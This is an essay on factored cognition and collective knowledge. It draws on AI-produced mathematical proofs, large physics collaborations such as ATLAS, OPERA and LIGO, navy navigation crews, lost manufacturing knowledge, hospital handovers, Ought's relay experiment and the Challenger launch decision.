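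In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, nine mathematicians, including Gowers, verified the argument. In August, OpenAI published ten more results, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that each came with a formal proof.

In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the smooth flow of a fluid can break down. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it, exchanging 2.7 million messages and writing roughly 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Another model then spent 17 hours formalizing the proof in Lean.

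This differs from the tree of helpers in Ought's thought experiment because each agent did far more than a helper could in 15 minutes. Each one wrote 13 million tokens on average, about as much as a hundred novels, and sent 270 messages. We can't tell from these totals how the agents divided the problem, or whether some of them kept track of the whole.

Mathematicians told NPR that they believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). In October a team led by Anders Hansen showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs (*OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hindustan Times, 2026). If so, Lean has verified the theorem but not the written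 argument that people are trying to read.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). They provide little evidence for splitting problems, because most came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

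Most of the main results still lack a formal proof; about 42% had one in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland, the Polymath8 participant, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, did not endorse the findings.

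OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, points out that none of the three had a Lean proof. Lean would almost certainly have rejected the faulty step, and the other two papers could not then have built on it unnoticed.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Outside experts have examined only part of the collection. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who works with Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

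## Trusting results that no member can check alone

Experimental physicists often publish results that none of them could check alone, and no proof checker can do it for them. The philosopher John Hardwig asked what entitles them to believe such results. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes a short physics paper from 1983 about charmed particles, which contain a certain kind of quark. It had 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, told Hardwig how they had done the work:

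- Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years.
- About 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting the data.
- Five groups in different places looked through more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 with charmed particles. One group spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data.

Many of the authors didn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result had required it. Hardwig called this epistemic dependence, which means believing something because of reasons that someone else has and that the believer can't check.

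### Who knows the result?

Hardwig illustrated the problem with five people, A to E. He used only letters for what they know, but with steps from this kind of experiment filled in, his example looks like this:

- A knows how strong the beam was.
- B knows how many charmed particles appeared.
- C takes A's figure and works out how many photons hit the target.
- D takes B's and C's figures and works out how often a photon produces a charmed particle.
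- E takes D's word for it.

This is a small decomposition tree. D has the answer but hasn't seen the evidence for either of the figures behind it. Hardwig thought this left two options. Either D and E know the answer without having the evidence, and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the group knows it, and D may say "we know" but not "I know". He left the choice to the reader but suspected that most would find the second option easier to accept, because then whoever knows something still has the evidence for it.

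He also pointed out that E's belief adds no evidence for the result. Even if a thousand people trust D, the evidence is still only what A and B measured. The same is true when many workers in a tree approve an answer because they trust the subanswers below it.

Other philosophers have disagreed about whether a group can know something. Uygun Tunç (2023), in *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, contrasts two views of large physics experiments. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who observed experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, thought the experiment itself is the knower, including its instruments and everything its members tell one another. The philosopher Ronald Giere thought this went too far, because a system of people and machines can produce knowledge without having a mind. He preferred to say only that an experiment has shown something, without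 naming anyone who knows it.

De Ridder (2014), in *Epistemic dependence and collective scientific knowledge*, argues that scientific knowledge can belong to a group. He thinks such knowledge requires access to the grounds for a claim and to how those grounds support it. If scientists depend on one another strongly enough, only the group can meet this condition directly.

In an example by Alexander Bird, a mathematician proves that if p is true, so is q, and a physicist establishes p. The two never talk to each other, and an assistant publishes q by prior arrangement. Bird says the team knows q although no member does. Uygun Tunç replies that nothing in the example would change if both researchers were dead, so it is hard to see what makes them a team. She also cites Jennifer Lackey's objection that it would be irrational for a group to act on something none of its members know.

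Uygun Tunç's own view is that groups produce such knowledge but individuals possess it. A scientist can know a result that others helped to produce if three conditions hold:

1. She understands how the findings support the claim.
2. She contributed to the research, at least by criticising it.
3. She can find out what the other critics found, and at least whether anyone has found a serious problem.

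This seems more useful than asking whether the group has a mind, because it identifies what a person at the top of a tree would need. That person can usually see how the subanswers support the answer. But a tree that passes only answers upward doesn't meet the third condition, because the person at the top doesn't learn who checked the subanswers, how they checked them, or what they found.

Hardwig argued in 1991 that a researcher who relies on a colleague's result has to trust the colleague's character. The colleague must be honest, competent, careful and aware of the limits of what they know. Nobody in a large collaboration can judge the character of thousands of colleagues, so Uygun Tunç bases trust instead on properties of the organization that members can monitor, such as a sensible division of labour and reliable communication.

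*Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice* (2014) calls a scientist's dependence on a colleague opaque if she lacks the expertise to do the colleague's work or assess it thoroughly. A physicist who relies on an engineer's magnet is usually in this position. The tree of copies in Ought's thought experiment avoids opaque dependence because any helper could redo another's 15 minutes of work, though none could redo the work of the whole tree.

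### How ATLAS was argued into shape

ATLAS, a detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider that helped to discover the Higgs boson in 2012, shows how a collaboration can earn this kind of trust. Nearly 3,000 people from 175 institutions worked on it over 18 years. In *Justification and Interlaced Knowledge at ATLAS, CERN*, Tuertscher, Garud and Kumaraswamy (2014) studied how they did it, using minutes, emails and 108 interviews.

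Separate groups designed the main subsystems. The inner detector tracks particles close to the collision, the calorimeter around it measures their energy, and the muon spectrometer on the outside measures muons, which pass through the other two. Large magnets bend the particles' paths. No manager could order a group to change its design. The institutions had signed only an unenforceable memorandum. Each had one vote, and decisions required a two-thirds majority.

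Several groups wanted to build the same subsystem with different technologies, so the collaboration set up review panels. Supporters of each design had to circulate their calculations in advance. Their rivals studied the calculations and sent written questions, which one scientist called "nasty questions", and the supporters had to answer them at the next meeting. The panels also included people who worked on other subsystems, and anyone in the collaboration could follow the discussion and comment. Some panels took one to two years to reach a recommendation.

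Hardwig argued that non-experts should usually defer to experts. This was difficult at ATLAS because some of the technologies didn't exist yet and nobody could be sure whose expertise applied. People therefore asked one another for reasons.

In the process, many of them learned a good deal about their rivals' designs and about neighbouring subsystems, though no one knew everything. Tuertscher and colleagues use the term "interlaced knowledge" for the resulting pockets of shared knowledge within and between the groups.

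### Why sealed pieces would not have worked

In late 1994 the groups agreed on interfaces and began to work on their subsystems in parallel. If the interfaces had been complete, they could have stopped talking to one another. But the magnet soon turned out to be too expensive and risky, and a working group recommended reducing it from 12 coils to 8 and its inner width from 10 metres to 9.4. That set off a series of further problems:

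1. The smaller magnet left only 90% of the space for the subsystems inside it, and the inner detector's electronics no longer fitted.
2. A task force made room by opening gaps between the calorimeter and the muon spectrometer and redesigning the latter.
3. The cables to the relocated electronics passed close to power supplies, whose magnetic fields caused noise in the signals.
4. Shielding protected the cables, but particles would interact with the extra material and disturb the calorimeter's measurements.

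A group that knew only its own subsystem and the agreed interfaces could have solved its own problem at each step without noticing the next one. Overlapping knowledge also helped in choosing a coolant for the inner detector. The detector's engineers favoured binary ice because it removes heat well, but scientists working on other subsystems pointed out that it might harm theirs, for example if water leaked. The task force then proposed a different cooling system, which also needed less material.

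Tuertscher and colleagues also compared two of the groups. The first panel for the muon spectrometer mostly listened to presentations and answered repeated questions by referring people to old minutes. The groups whose designs it rejected revolted, and the collaboration threw out its recommendation. The panel had overlooked production and installation problems that the rival groups knew about. After that, its reviews became much more thorough.

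The calorimeter's panel had been thorough from the start. Unexpected technical problems later delayed 9% of the calorimeter group's design tasks, by an average of 2.7 months, and 14% of the muon group's, by an average of 6.7 months.

These figures are only weak support for the value of overlapping knowledge. They compare two groups that built very different equipment, and one job may have been harder. The records of delays begin only in 1997, when the muon group had already largely caught up in how well it justified its decisions and how much it knew about other subsystems. The early neglect may still have caused later delays, but we can't tell from these data. The stories of the magnet and the coolant are better evidence because they show who noticed what.

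ATLAS was still a divided project, and most members knew little about most of the detector. Overlapping knowledge doesn't have to require many people. Ten subsystems form 45 pairs, so 45 people who each understand a different pair could cover them all. That may be enough when problems spread from one part to the next, as they did after the change to the magnet. But each person would need far more than 15 minutes to understand two subsystems.

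### Two detectors for one collider

People who understand how the parts fit can still overlook something, so physicists also check the whole result. The most expensive way is to build a second detector. A rival collaboration built CMS at another point on the same collider, with a different arrangement of magnets and a different kind of calorimeter. In July 2012 both collaborations announced a new particle. ATLAS measured its mass as about 126 gigaelectronvolts (a unit of mass and energy), and CMS measured it as about 125.

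A faulty cable or programming mistake in one detector was very unlikely to produce nearly the same false particle signal in the other. Each group could benefit from this without understanding the other's equipment or finding out which of its own parts might be faulty. The second detector provided a check, as a second human computer did in de Prony's workshop, but it used different equipment and a different method.

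Using two detectors doesn't rule out a shared mistake, because ATLAS and CMS rely on the same collider, much of the same theory and some of the same simulation software. Both can also record a similar excess by chance. In December 2015 both reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected at around 750 gigaelectronvolts, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about a possible new particle. With more data, the excess had disappeared by August 2016. Neither detector had been faulty, but both groups search at many energies, so chance excesses are common and two occasionally coincide.

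### Hiding the answer from the analysts

A second detector doesn't help if both groups stop looking for mistakes as soon as they get the result they expect. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 103 but everyone expects 100. The analysis contains two mistakes, one that adds 5 and one that subtracts 3, so the first result is 105. This looks wrong, so the physicists search until they find the mistake that added 5. Now they get 100, so they stop looking and publish. If they had kept looking, they would have found the other mistake.

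In a blind analysis, physicists have a computer add a secret number to their result, or hide the part of the data where a signal would appear. If the secret number is 37 and the result is 105, they see 142. If correcting their first mistake lowers the result to 100, they see 137. They can't tell from either figure whether to stop looking for mistakes, so they have to decide beforehand which checks to do and then do them all. They reveal the secret number at the end and agree not to change the analysis afterwards.

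Blinding removes one reason for doing too few checks, but it doesn't add new checks or correct wrong data. A mistake that none of the planned checks can detect will still be there when the physicists reveal the result.

### A false signal in LIGO

LIGO is a pair of detectors in the United States that measure tiny movements of mirrors to detect gravitational waves from colliding stars and black holes. For years they found nothing, and nobody could be sure the collaboration would recognise a real wave. So a few people had permission to secretly move the mirrors as a wave would. The other members knew this might happen but not when.

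On 16 September 2010 the detectors recorded a fake signal that looked like two massive objects spiralling into each other. Members spent about six months analysing it, estimated that noise alone would produce such a signal only about once in 7,000 years, and wrote a paper announcing a discovery. They learned that the signal was fake in March 2011, when the leaders opened an envelope at a meeting of the collaboration and told them.

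This check covered more steps than the other two. It tested the detectors, the software, the people who interpreted the output and the reviewers of the paper, without anyone having to know in advance which might fail. It could have revealed that the software threw away real signals, or that the members were too cautious to believe one.

However, finding one fake signal doesn't show how often the collaboration would mistake noise for a wave. The fake also followed the same theory that the search software relied on, so if real waves had looked quite different, the members could have passed the test and still missed every real wave. And the test is only possible where someone can produce a realistic fake with a known answer. Physicists could do this because they could calculate what a wave should look like long before anyone had detected one.

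### A loose connector

OPERA was a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy that recorded neutrinos sent from CERN, about 730 kilometres away. In September 2011 its collaboration of about 160 physicists reported that the neutrinos had arrived roughly 61 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. If correct, the result contradicted a basic principle of physics, that nothing travels faster than light. The physicists had searched for a mistake for months, and some refused to sign the paper. When the collaboration announced the result, it asked other physicists to help find the error.

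The cause was a loose connector on the 8.3-kilometre optical fibre that carried the time from a GPS receiver on the surface to the detector's clock underground. Years earlier, someone had measured the signal's delay as 40,996 nanoseconds, and the analysis subtracted this figure. But the connector had not been fully screwed in since 2008, so less light got through and the underground receiver took about 73 nanoseconds longer to register each pulse. The detector's clock ran behind by that amount, and neutrinos seemed to arrive early. A second fault, in the clock itself, had the opposite effect and hid part of the error.

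Before and after the announcement, physicists made many checks, most of which could not have found this fault:

| Check | Result | Could it reveal the late clock signal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surveyors measured the distance | Known to within 20 centimetres | No |
| Swiss and German measurement institutes tested the GPS timing between the two sites | Correct to within a few nanoseconds | No, the fault came after the GPS receiver |
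| Analysts worked blind, using an outdated calibration until the end | 61 nanoseconds early | No, the data were already wrong |
| CERN sent much shorter pulses, so that departure times were clearer | 62 nanoseconds early | No, the time came through the same fibre |
| Members measured the fibre's delay again in December 2011 | 73 nanoseconds too long | Yes |
| Physicists compared OPERA's clock with that of LVD, a neighbouring detector | A jump of about 73 nanoseconds between 2008 and 2011 | Yes |
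| Another neighbouring detector, ICARUS, timed neutrinos from the same beam | Not early | Yes, though not where the fault was |

The comparison with LVD used about 300 muons from space that had passed through both detectors over the years. Such a muon always takes about the same time to get from one detector to the other, so the difference between the two recorded times should stay constant. The two collaborations' records had contained evidence of a fault since 2008, but nobody had compared them before the announcement.

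OPERA's members depended on whoever had measured the fibre, much as D depended on A. Nobody had been dishonest or incompetent, and the number was correct when it was measured. But the connection later changed, and nobody told the analysts because nobody knew. Repeating every calculation in the paper would not have revealed the error.

Many physicists doubted the result without knowing anything about the fibre. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light-years away had arrived within hours of its light. If they had travelled as fast as OPERA's neutrinos seemed to, they would have arrived about four years before the light. This was a good reason to keep looking for a mistake, though it didn't prove OPERA wrong, because the 1987 neutrinos had much less energy. A worker asked only to subtract 40,996 would not have had this reason to doubt the result.

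### Knowing the parts and knowing how they fit

Someone could understand every part of a project and still miss how the parts constrain one another. An engineer might know how to shield a cable and how a calorimeter measures energy, but not consider how the shielding affects the calorimeter. Conversely, someone can know that extra material near the calorimeter spoils its measurements without being able to build either the shielding or the calorimeter.

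ATLAS produced reliable results even though no member understood every part of the work, and the same was true of the physicists Hardwig describes. This supports factored cognition, since it means a reliable result doesn't require one mind that could have produced or checked all of it.

ATLAS did have people who understood how the parts constrained one another. This knowledge was incomplete and spread across many members, who had to extend it whenever a new problem came up. OPERA's members also knew how the delays in their own timing system added up, but they had not used a constraint between their detector and the neighbouring one. A bounded-context worker could easily have checked that constraint by comparing the two detectors' lists of times, but someone who knew about both detectors first had to realise that the same muons passed through them.

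## Carrying knowledge across people and shifts

OPERA's analysts relied on a delay that somebody else had measured years earlier. Most organizations depend in this way on people who have since gone home, changed jobs or retired. Some of what those people knew survives in instruments, documents and habits, and some is lost. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied where such knowledge is held while people work, by observing a US Navy bridge crew that had to find its ship's position every few minutes.

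### Three lines on a chart

Hutchins described the work in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, summarize how a team of up to ten people guided the ship through San Diego harbour. They usually repeated this cycle every three minutes:

1. Two people, one on each side of the ship, look at landmarks through a telescopic sight and read off each landmark's bearing, which is its direction in degrees.
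2. They report the bearings by telephone to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. The plotter, who stands beside the recorder, sets each bearing on a protractor and draws a line through that landmark on the chart. The ship must be somewhere on the line.
4. With three lines, the plotter can see where the ship is, because they should all cross at its position.

Nobody has to do trigonometry, because drawing the lines on an accurate chart replaces it. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, quotes Hutchins's remark that each step is "a trivial task for the person who performs it". Hutchins's approach to thinking, which he called distributed cognition, treats the people and their tools as one system and follows the information from the sights to the chart.

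Two lines are enough to locate the ship, and the third is a check. In practice the three lines form a small triangle, and a large one means that something went wrong. For *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins watched such teams on several ships and found that they made surprisingly many errors but caught nearly all of them before anyone outside the team could notice.

The triangle was only one reason for this. People also corrected mistakes they saw or overheard colleagues making, and they usually knew the colleague's job. Sailors start with the simplest task, taking bearings, and move on to recording and plotting, so they learn the jobs in the same order that information passes through them. A plotter who receives an odd bearing probably once misread the same scale himself. Seifert and Hutchins don't think anyone designed the careers with this in mind.

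The people taking bearings caught fewer of their own errors than they could have. They often acted as "meter readers", reporting three digits without thinking about the direction. They knew what the numbers were for but had no need to think about it. Someone looking at a lighthouse in the east could therefore report 280 degrees, which is nearly due west, and not notice.

The team therefore combined two arrangements. Blomberg points out that the telephone line carried little information, in a well-defined form, much like the connection between two of Simon's rooms. The work at the far end was close to a self-contained subtask. The recorder and plotter shared a table, and each could see and hear nearly everything the other did.

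### The missing three degrees

On one trip that Hutchins recorded, the ship's main gyrocompass failed as it was entering a narrow channel. The sights no longer gave true bearings, only the angle between the landmark and the ship's own heading. The crew had to calculate each true bearing, as Hutchins (2010), in *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight*, explains:

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

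Variation is the difference between magnetic and true north in that area. Deviation is a small error that the ship causes in the compass, and it changes with the heading. If the compass shows 225 degrees, the deviation is 3, the variation is 14 and the relative bearing is 40, then the true bearing is their sum, 282 degrees.

The first three numbers are the same for all three landmarks. Someone who adds them up once and then adds each relative bearing needs five additions per position, while someone who starts over for each landmark needs nine. The crew did not begin with the shorter method. The plotter had the compass heading and the recorder had the relative bearings, and each tended to start from whatever number he had at hand. When the plotter couldn't keep up doing the sums in his head, he fetched a calculator. Later he gave it to the recorder and told him what to add. The calculator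 changed who did what, but it made them neither faster nor more accurate. After more than thirty lines they regularly added the shared numbers first, and eventually they called the result the "total".

Nobody had planned this sensible division of the arithmetic. A course guide, UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 8*, stresses that no picture of the team's overall activity guided the changes. Hutchins concluded that the organization had discovered the solution before any of its members did.

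But the crew was well placed to make such a discovery because they repeated the same sum dozens of times and could drop whatever made it harder. This is somewhat like the workers in Marengo and Dosi's simulations, who changed one part at a time. A tree of workers that gets a question only once doesn't have repeated attempts in which to find a good division of the work.

The crew also used the wrong formula, leaving out the deviation for the first 38 lines. An error of 3 degrees moves a line by about 210 yards if the landmark is two nautical miles away. With three landmarks at that distance, spaced evenly around the ship, the lines form a triangle with sides of about 725 yards, which is useless in a narrow channel.

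The plotter complained about the "monstrous" triangles and tried to find out which line was wrong. In fact all three were wrong by the same amount. He slid the protractor around on the chart to see what would make the triangle smaller, and found that the first two lines both needed a slight clockwise turn. As he started on the third, he drew a sharp breath and put the protractor down. He went to look at the table of deviations posted near the magnetic compass, came back and told the others to add three to everything. The next triangle was small. (Hutchins speculates that the feel of turning the protractor helped produce the idea.)

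Another crew member asked whether they were adding three because they were now measuring relative bearings. The plotter said no, it was because the ship was heading southwest. Either explanation would have given the right answer at that moment, but someone who believed the wrong one would have kept adding three after the ship turned and the deviation changed.

So the crew drifted into an efficient way of doing the sum, but one person had to notice that the sum was incomplete. He could do so because he had all three lines in front of him and knew what deviation was. He also needed some luck with the geometry, because if a ship and its three landmarks lie on one circle, the same error in every bearing makes the lines cross at a single, wrong point.

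### Markers on a dial and overheard calls

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, also from 1995, Hutchins described how two airline pilots prepare to land. As the plane slows, they extend parts of its wings in stages, and each stage has a minimum safe speed that depends on the plane's weight. The pilots find the card for the plane's weight, put it where both can see it, and push small markers along the rim of each airspeed dial to the speeds on the card. They can then compare the needle with the markers instead of remembering the numbers.

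A pilot who took over halfway through the descent could read the speeds from the dial, provided they knew what the markers meant. The two pilots have separate dials, so each can notice if the other sets a marker wrongly. But if both used the card for the wrong weight, their dials would agree and both would be wrong, just as the results of de Prony's computers agreed and were wrong when they shared a bad starting line.

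Knowledge can also spread through a room without anyone sending it. In the early 1990s, the sociologists Christian Heath and Paul Luff studied a London Underground control room where one person directed the trains and another made announcements to passengers. Blomberg reports that each paid some attention to what the other was doing, and acted in ways that kept the other informed. If the controller told a driver over the phone to turn back early, his colleague could start warning passengers before the call had ended. A written procedure for the two jobs might list the messages they exchange but omit what they learn this way, because neither of them thinks of it as a message.

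Members of these crews overheard one another, and those on the ship had also spent years in one another's jobs. Both gave them a lot of context that their own tasks did not require, much like the overlapping knowledge at ATLAS. Anyone who cites these crews in support of factored cognition has to allow for that extra context.

Some philosophers, several of whom Blomberg discusses, also object to calling such a crew a thinker. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accept that the crew and its tools compute something but deny that this is cognition, which they think happens only in brains. Ronald Giere, who also objected to calling a physics experiment a knower, accepts the term "cognitive system" but thinks only the plotter and perhaps one or two others know where the ship is. Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, replies in effect that no experiment could settle the matter,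 because distributed cognition is a perspective and makes no empirical claims of its own. The dispute matters little for factored cognition, because what the bearing takers knew doesn't depend on what we call the crew.

### What shipyards forget

These crews could keep their knowledge alive by using it every day in the same room. Economists have tried to measure what happens when production slows or people leave. During the Second World War, American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo ships of one standard design, and needed far less labour for the later ones. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple asked in 1990 whether the yards kept what they had learned. They treated a yard's knowledge as a stock that grows with each ship and shrinks every month:

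K(this month) = λ × K(last month) + ships built this month

If λ is 1, a yard loses no knowledge. A λ of about 0.75 best explained the yards' output, meaning they lost about a quarter of their knowledge each month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building for a year would have kept about 3% of its knowledge (0.75¹²).

In 2007 Peter Thompson re-examined the Liberty ships and estimated a much lower loss, roughly 4 to 6% a month. Lanier Benkard had found a similar rate in 2000 for Lockheed's TriStar airliner. Each plane took more labour to build after production slowed in the mid-1970s, even though Lockheed had by then built more of them in total. A new version of the plane explained some of this, but Benkard also estimated that the firm lost 39% of its experience each year.

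The difference between these estimates is large in practice:

| Estimate | Lost per month | Left after a year without production | Most that steady production can accumulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | 25% | 3% | 4 months' worth |
| Thompson | 4–6% | 48–61% | 17–25 months' worth |
| Benkard | about 4% | 61% | about 24 months' worth |

The last column follows from the formula. A yard that builds the same number of ships every month approaches a stock of 1/(1 − λ) months' output, the level at which it loses as much each month as it gains. On the highest estimate, a yard would hardly benefit from work done more than a year ago.

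All three studies infer forgetting from the labour used, so anything else that made production less efficient after a slowdown could look like forgetting. They also don't show where the knowledge was held. Argote and her colleagues found no clear sign that yards that lost more workers forgot faster, perhaps because the jobs were simple and standardized. They found that yards which started later were more productive from the beginning than the first ones had been, but once production had begun, yards no longer seemed to learn from one another. It was apparently easier to give a new yard good plans and methods than to pass on improvements between yards already operating.

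### The recipe for Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead for submarine missiles. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge made Fogbank until 1989. When the government wanted to refurbish the warheads about ten years later, it had to make the material again. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the plant had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left.

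Engineers built a new facility and reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from the surviving records, but the product wasn't good enough. According to an account from Los Alamos, they eventually traced the problem to an ingredient. The modern process cleaned it more thoroughly than the old one had, which removed an impurity that Fogbank needed. The original workers had made good Fogbank for years without knowing about the impurity.

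Better records would have saved a lot of time, but even an honest and complete account by the old workers would have omitted the impurity. They could still have recorded which supplier they used and kept samples for a later chemist to compare with the new ingredient. A record of what people did can contain information that they didn't know was important and would have left out of an explanation of why it works.

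### Handing over a patient

Hospitals hand over their work several times a day. The doctor going home knows which patients are getting worse and what test results are due, and the next doctor may never have met them. I-PASS is a method for these conversations, named after the five things they should cover:

- Illness severity, for example whether the patient is stable or needs watching.
- Patient summary, including what brought the patient in and the plan for treatment.
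- Action list, with who does what and when.
- Situation awareness and contingency planning, meaning what might happen and what to do then.
- Synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points and asks questions.

Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced it at nine children's hospitals in North America and published the results in 2014. They compared 10,740 admissions from before and after the change:

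| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm from errors | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and the harm they caused by 30%, while unpreventable harm hardly changed, as we would expect if better handovers were the reason. The conversations still took about two and a half minutes per patient. But the study had no control group, and errors fell clearly at only six of the nine hospitals. The doctors had also received workshops, practice sessions and feedback from senior colleagues who watched them, so we can't tell how much the five points would have achieved alone.

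UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 5*, another guide to Hutchins's book, argues that people work out what a message means together, using whatever is around them, and rejects the idea that a sender packs a meaning into a message for the receiver to unpack. A doctor who hears "keep an eye on his breathing" can ask what would be a reason to worry, but someone who reads the same words in a note the next day has to guess.

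### A new programmer every ten minutes

Ought's relay experiment in autumn 2018 removed this possibility almost completely. Each programmer spent ten minutes on a mathematical puzzle that required a short program, then left the code and a shared document of notes to someone who hadn't seen the problem before. A typical puzzle asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. A programmer working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

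The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. One answer that counted as a failure was wrong by only 0.00000001. The volunteers spent an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, about as long as one person might have needed for many of them. The relay was therefore probably less efficient than one person, though nobody gave the same puzzles to people working alone. The time was spread unevenly, and only 25 puzzles got more than five players.

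John Wentworth has cited the relay as evidence against factored cognition, but the players were new to this kind of work and had little chance to develop better methods. On the other hand, the relay was easier than a decomposition tree in one respect, because only the players' time was limited, and they could all see the original puzzle and everything their predecessors had left.

That often stopped them. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole ten minutes reading it. As notes accumulate, reading can end a relay by using up all of a player's time. Suppose each player needs two minutes to write notes, and each player's notes add half a minute of reading for everyone who comes later. The first player has eight minutes for the puzzle, the second has seven and a half, and the seventeenth has none. The whole chain can spend at most 68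 minutes on the puzzle, however many players join.

Someone therefore has to shorten the notes as well as add to them. Without being told to, some players crossed out failed ideas, put labels in square brackets so that others knew what to skip, or spent a whole turn tidying up. In at least one document, the players wrote this down as a strategy.

The participant made the most progress when someone had left a clear, self-contained next step. For a puzzle about prime numbers, one such step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime. A programmer can do that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

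Finding a mistake was much harder to hand on in this form. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because one line of code was still wrong at the end. To spot the error, a player had to understand both the puzzle and the program, and ten minutes were rarely enough. A test with a known answer might have helped. If someone had solved a small version of the puzzle by hand and left the answer in the notes, any later player could have run the program on that version and seen that its answer was wrong, though not why.

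### What to write down

Suppose the worker planning line B in the bus example has thought of the detour but runs out of time. A useful note for the next worker would contain at least these things, with the worker's words in italics:

- The question and the best answer so far. *What is the cheapest way to run line B? Using the bridge, for 1,100,000 a year.*
- What the writer checked and what is only a guess. *The map shows a way around the bridge. I think a round trip would take 100 minutes, but I haven't timed it.*
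- What has already failed. *The town can't get a cheaper bridge permit. I asked.*
- One next step that fits into the reader's time. *Find out how long the detour takes at rush hour.*
- What to do with the result. *Up to 100 minutes, five buses are enough and the detour saves 100,000. If it takes longer, line B needs a sixth bus and the bridge is cheaper.*

The last item corresponds to the contingency plan in I-PASS. It lets someone who has never seen the timetable act correctly on either result. Without it, the next worker might report "105 minutes" and leave a third person to work out what that means.

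It is less obvious how much theory the note should include. The plotter's remark about the southwest heading shows that a reason can prevent mistakes when conditions change, but a wrong or partial reason can mislead. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) had people in chains adjust the weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. The wheels improved from person to person even though the participants didn't understand them any better. When people could also pass on their theories, the wheels were no faster, and those who inherited a partial theory tended to explore less and miss the rest of the explanation. It is probably safest to give the reason and say how sure one is of it.

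Writers are poor judges of whether their own notes are clear, since they already know what they meant. In a hospital, the incoming doctor can repeat the plan back while the outgoing doctor is still there. A bounded-context worker could similarly use the last two minutes to show the note to someone who knows nothing about the problem and ask what they would do first.

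## Getting warnings to the people who decide

A note in the relay or a hospital handover goes to someone who will continue the same work, but a warning usually has to go up to someone with many other decisions to make and little time for each. The best-documented case of such a warning failing is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

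Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was built from steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. Cold rubber is stiffer and takes longer to close a gap. On that cold morning, hot gas escaped through a joint in the right booster. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had argued against launching, but the officials who approved the launch didn't know this.

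### What each level heard

NASA had four levels of responsibility for a launch. Contractors such as Thiokol were Level IV, and the project managers above them were Level III. For the boosters, these managers worked for the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, was Level II, and Jesse Moore at headquarters was Level I. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, reconstructed what each of them knew about the danger from cold:

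| Who | What they knew before the launch |
| --- | --- |
| Thiokol's engineers | Cold slows the seal, so nobody should launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight |
| Thiokol's managers | The same, but they reversed the recommendation |
| Lawrence Mulloy and Stanley Reinartz, Marshall (Level III) | Both the first recommendation and the reversal |
| William Lucas, Marshall's director, who was outside the launch chain | Some people at Thiokol had opposed a launch below 53°F, but everyone now agreed there was no problem |
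| Aldrich (Level II) | Nothing |
| Moore (Level I) | Nothing |

The reversal happened during a teleconference on the evening of 27 January. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, argued that a cold O-ring would take longer to seal, but he couldn't quantify the danger when asked. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation not to launch, but that he wouldn't launch against it. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

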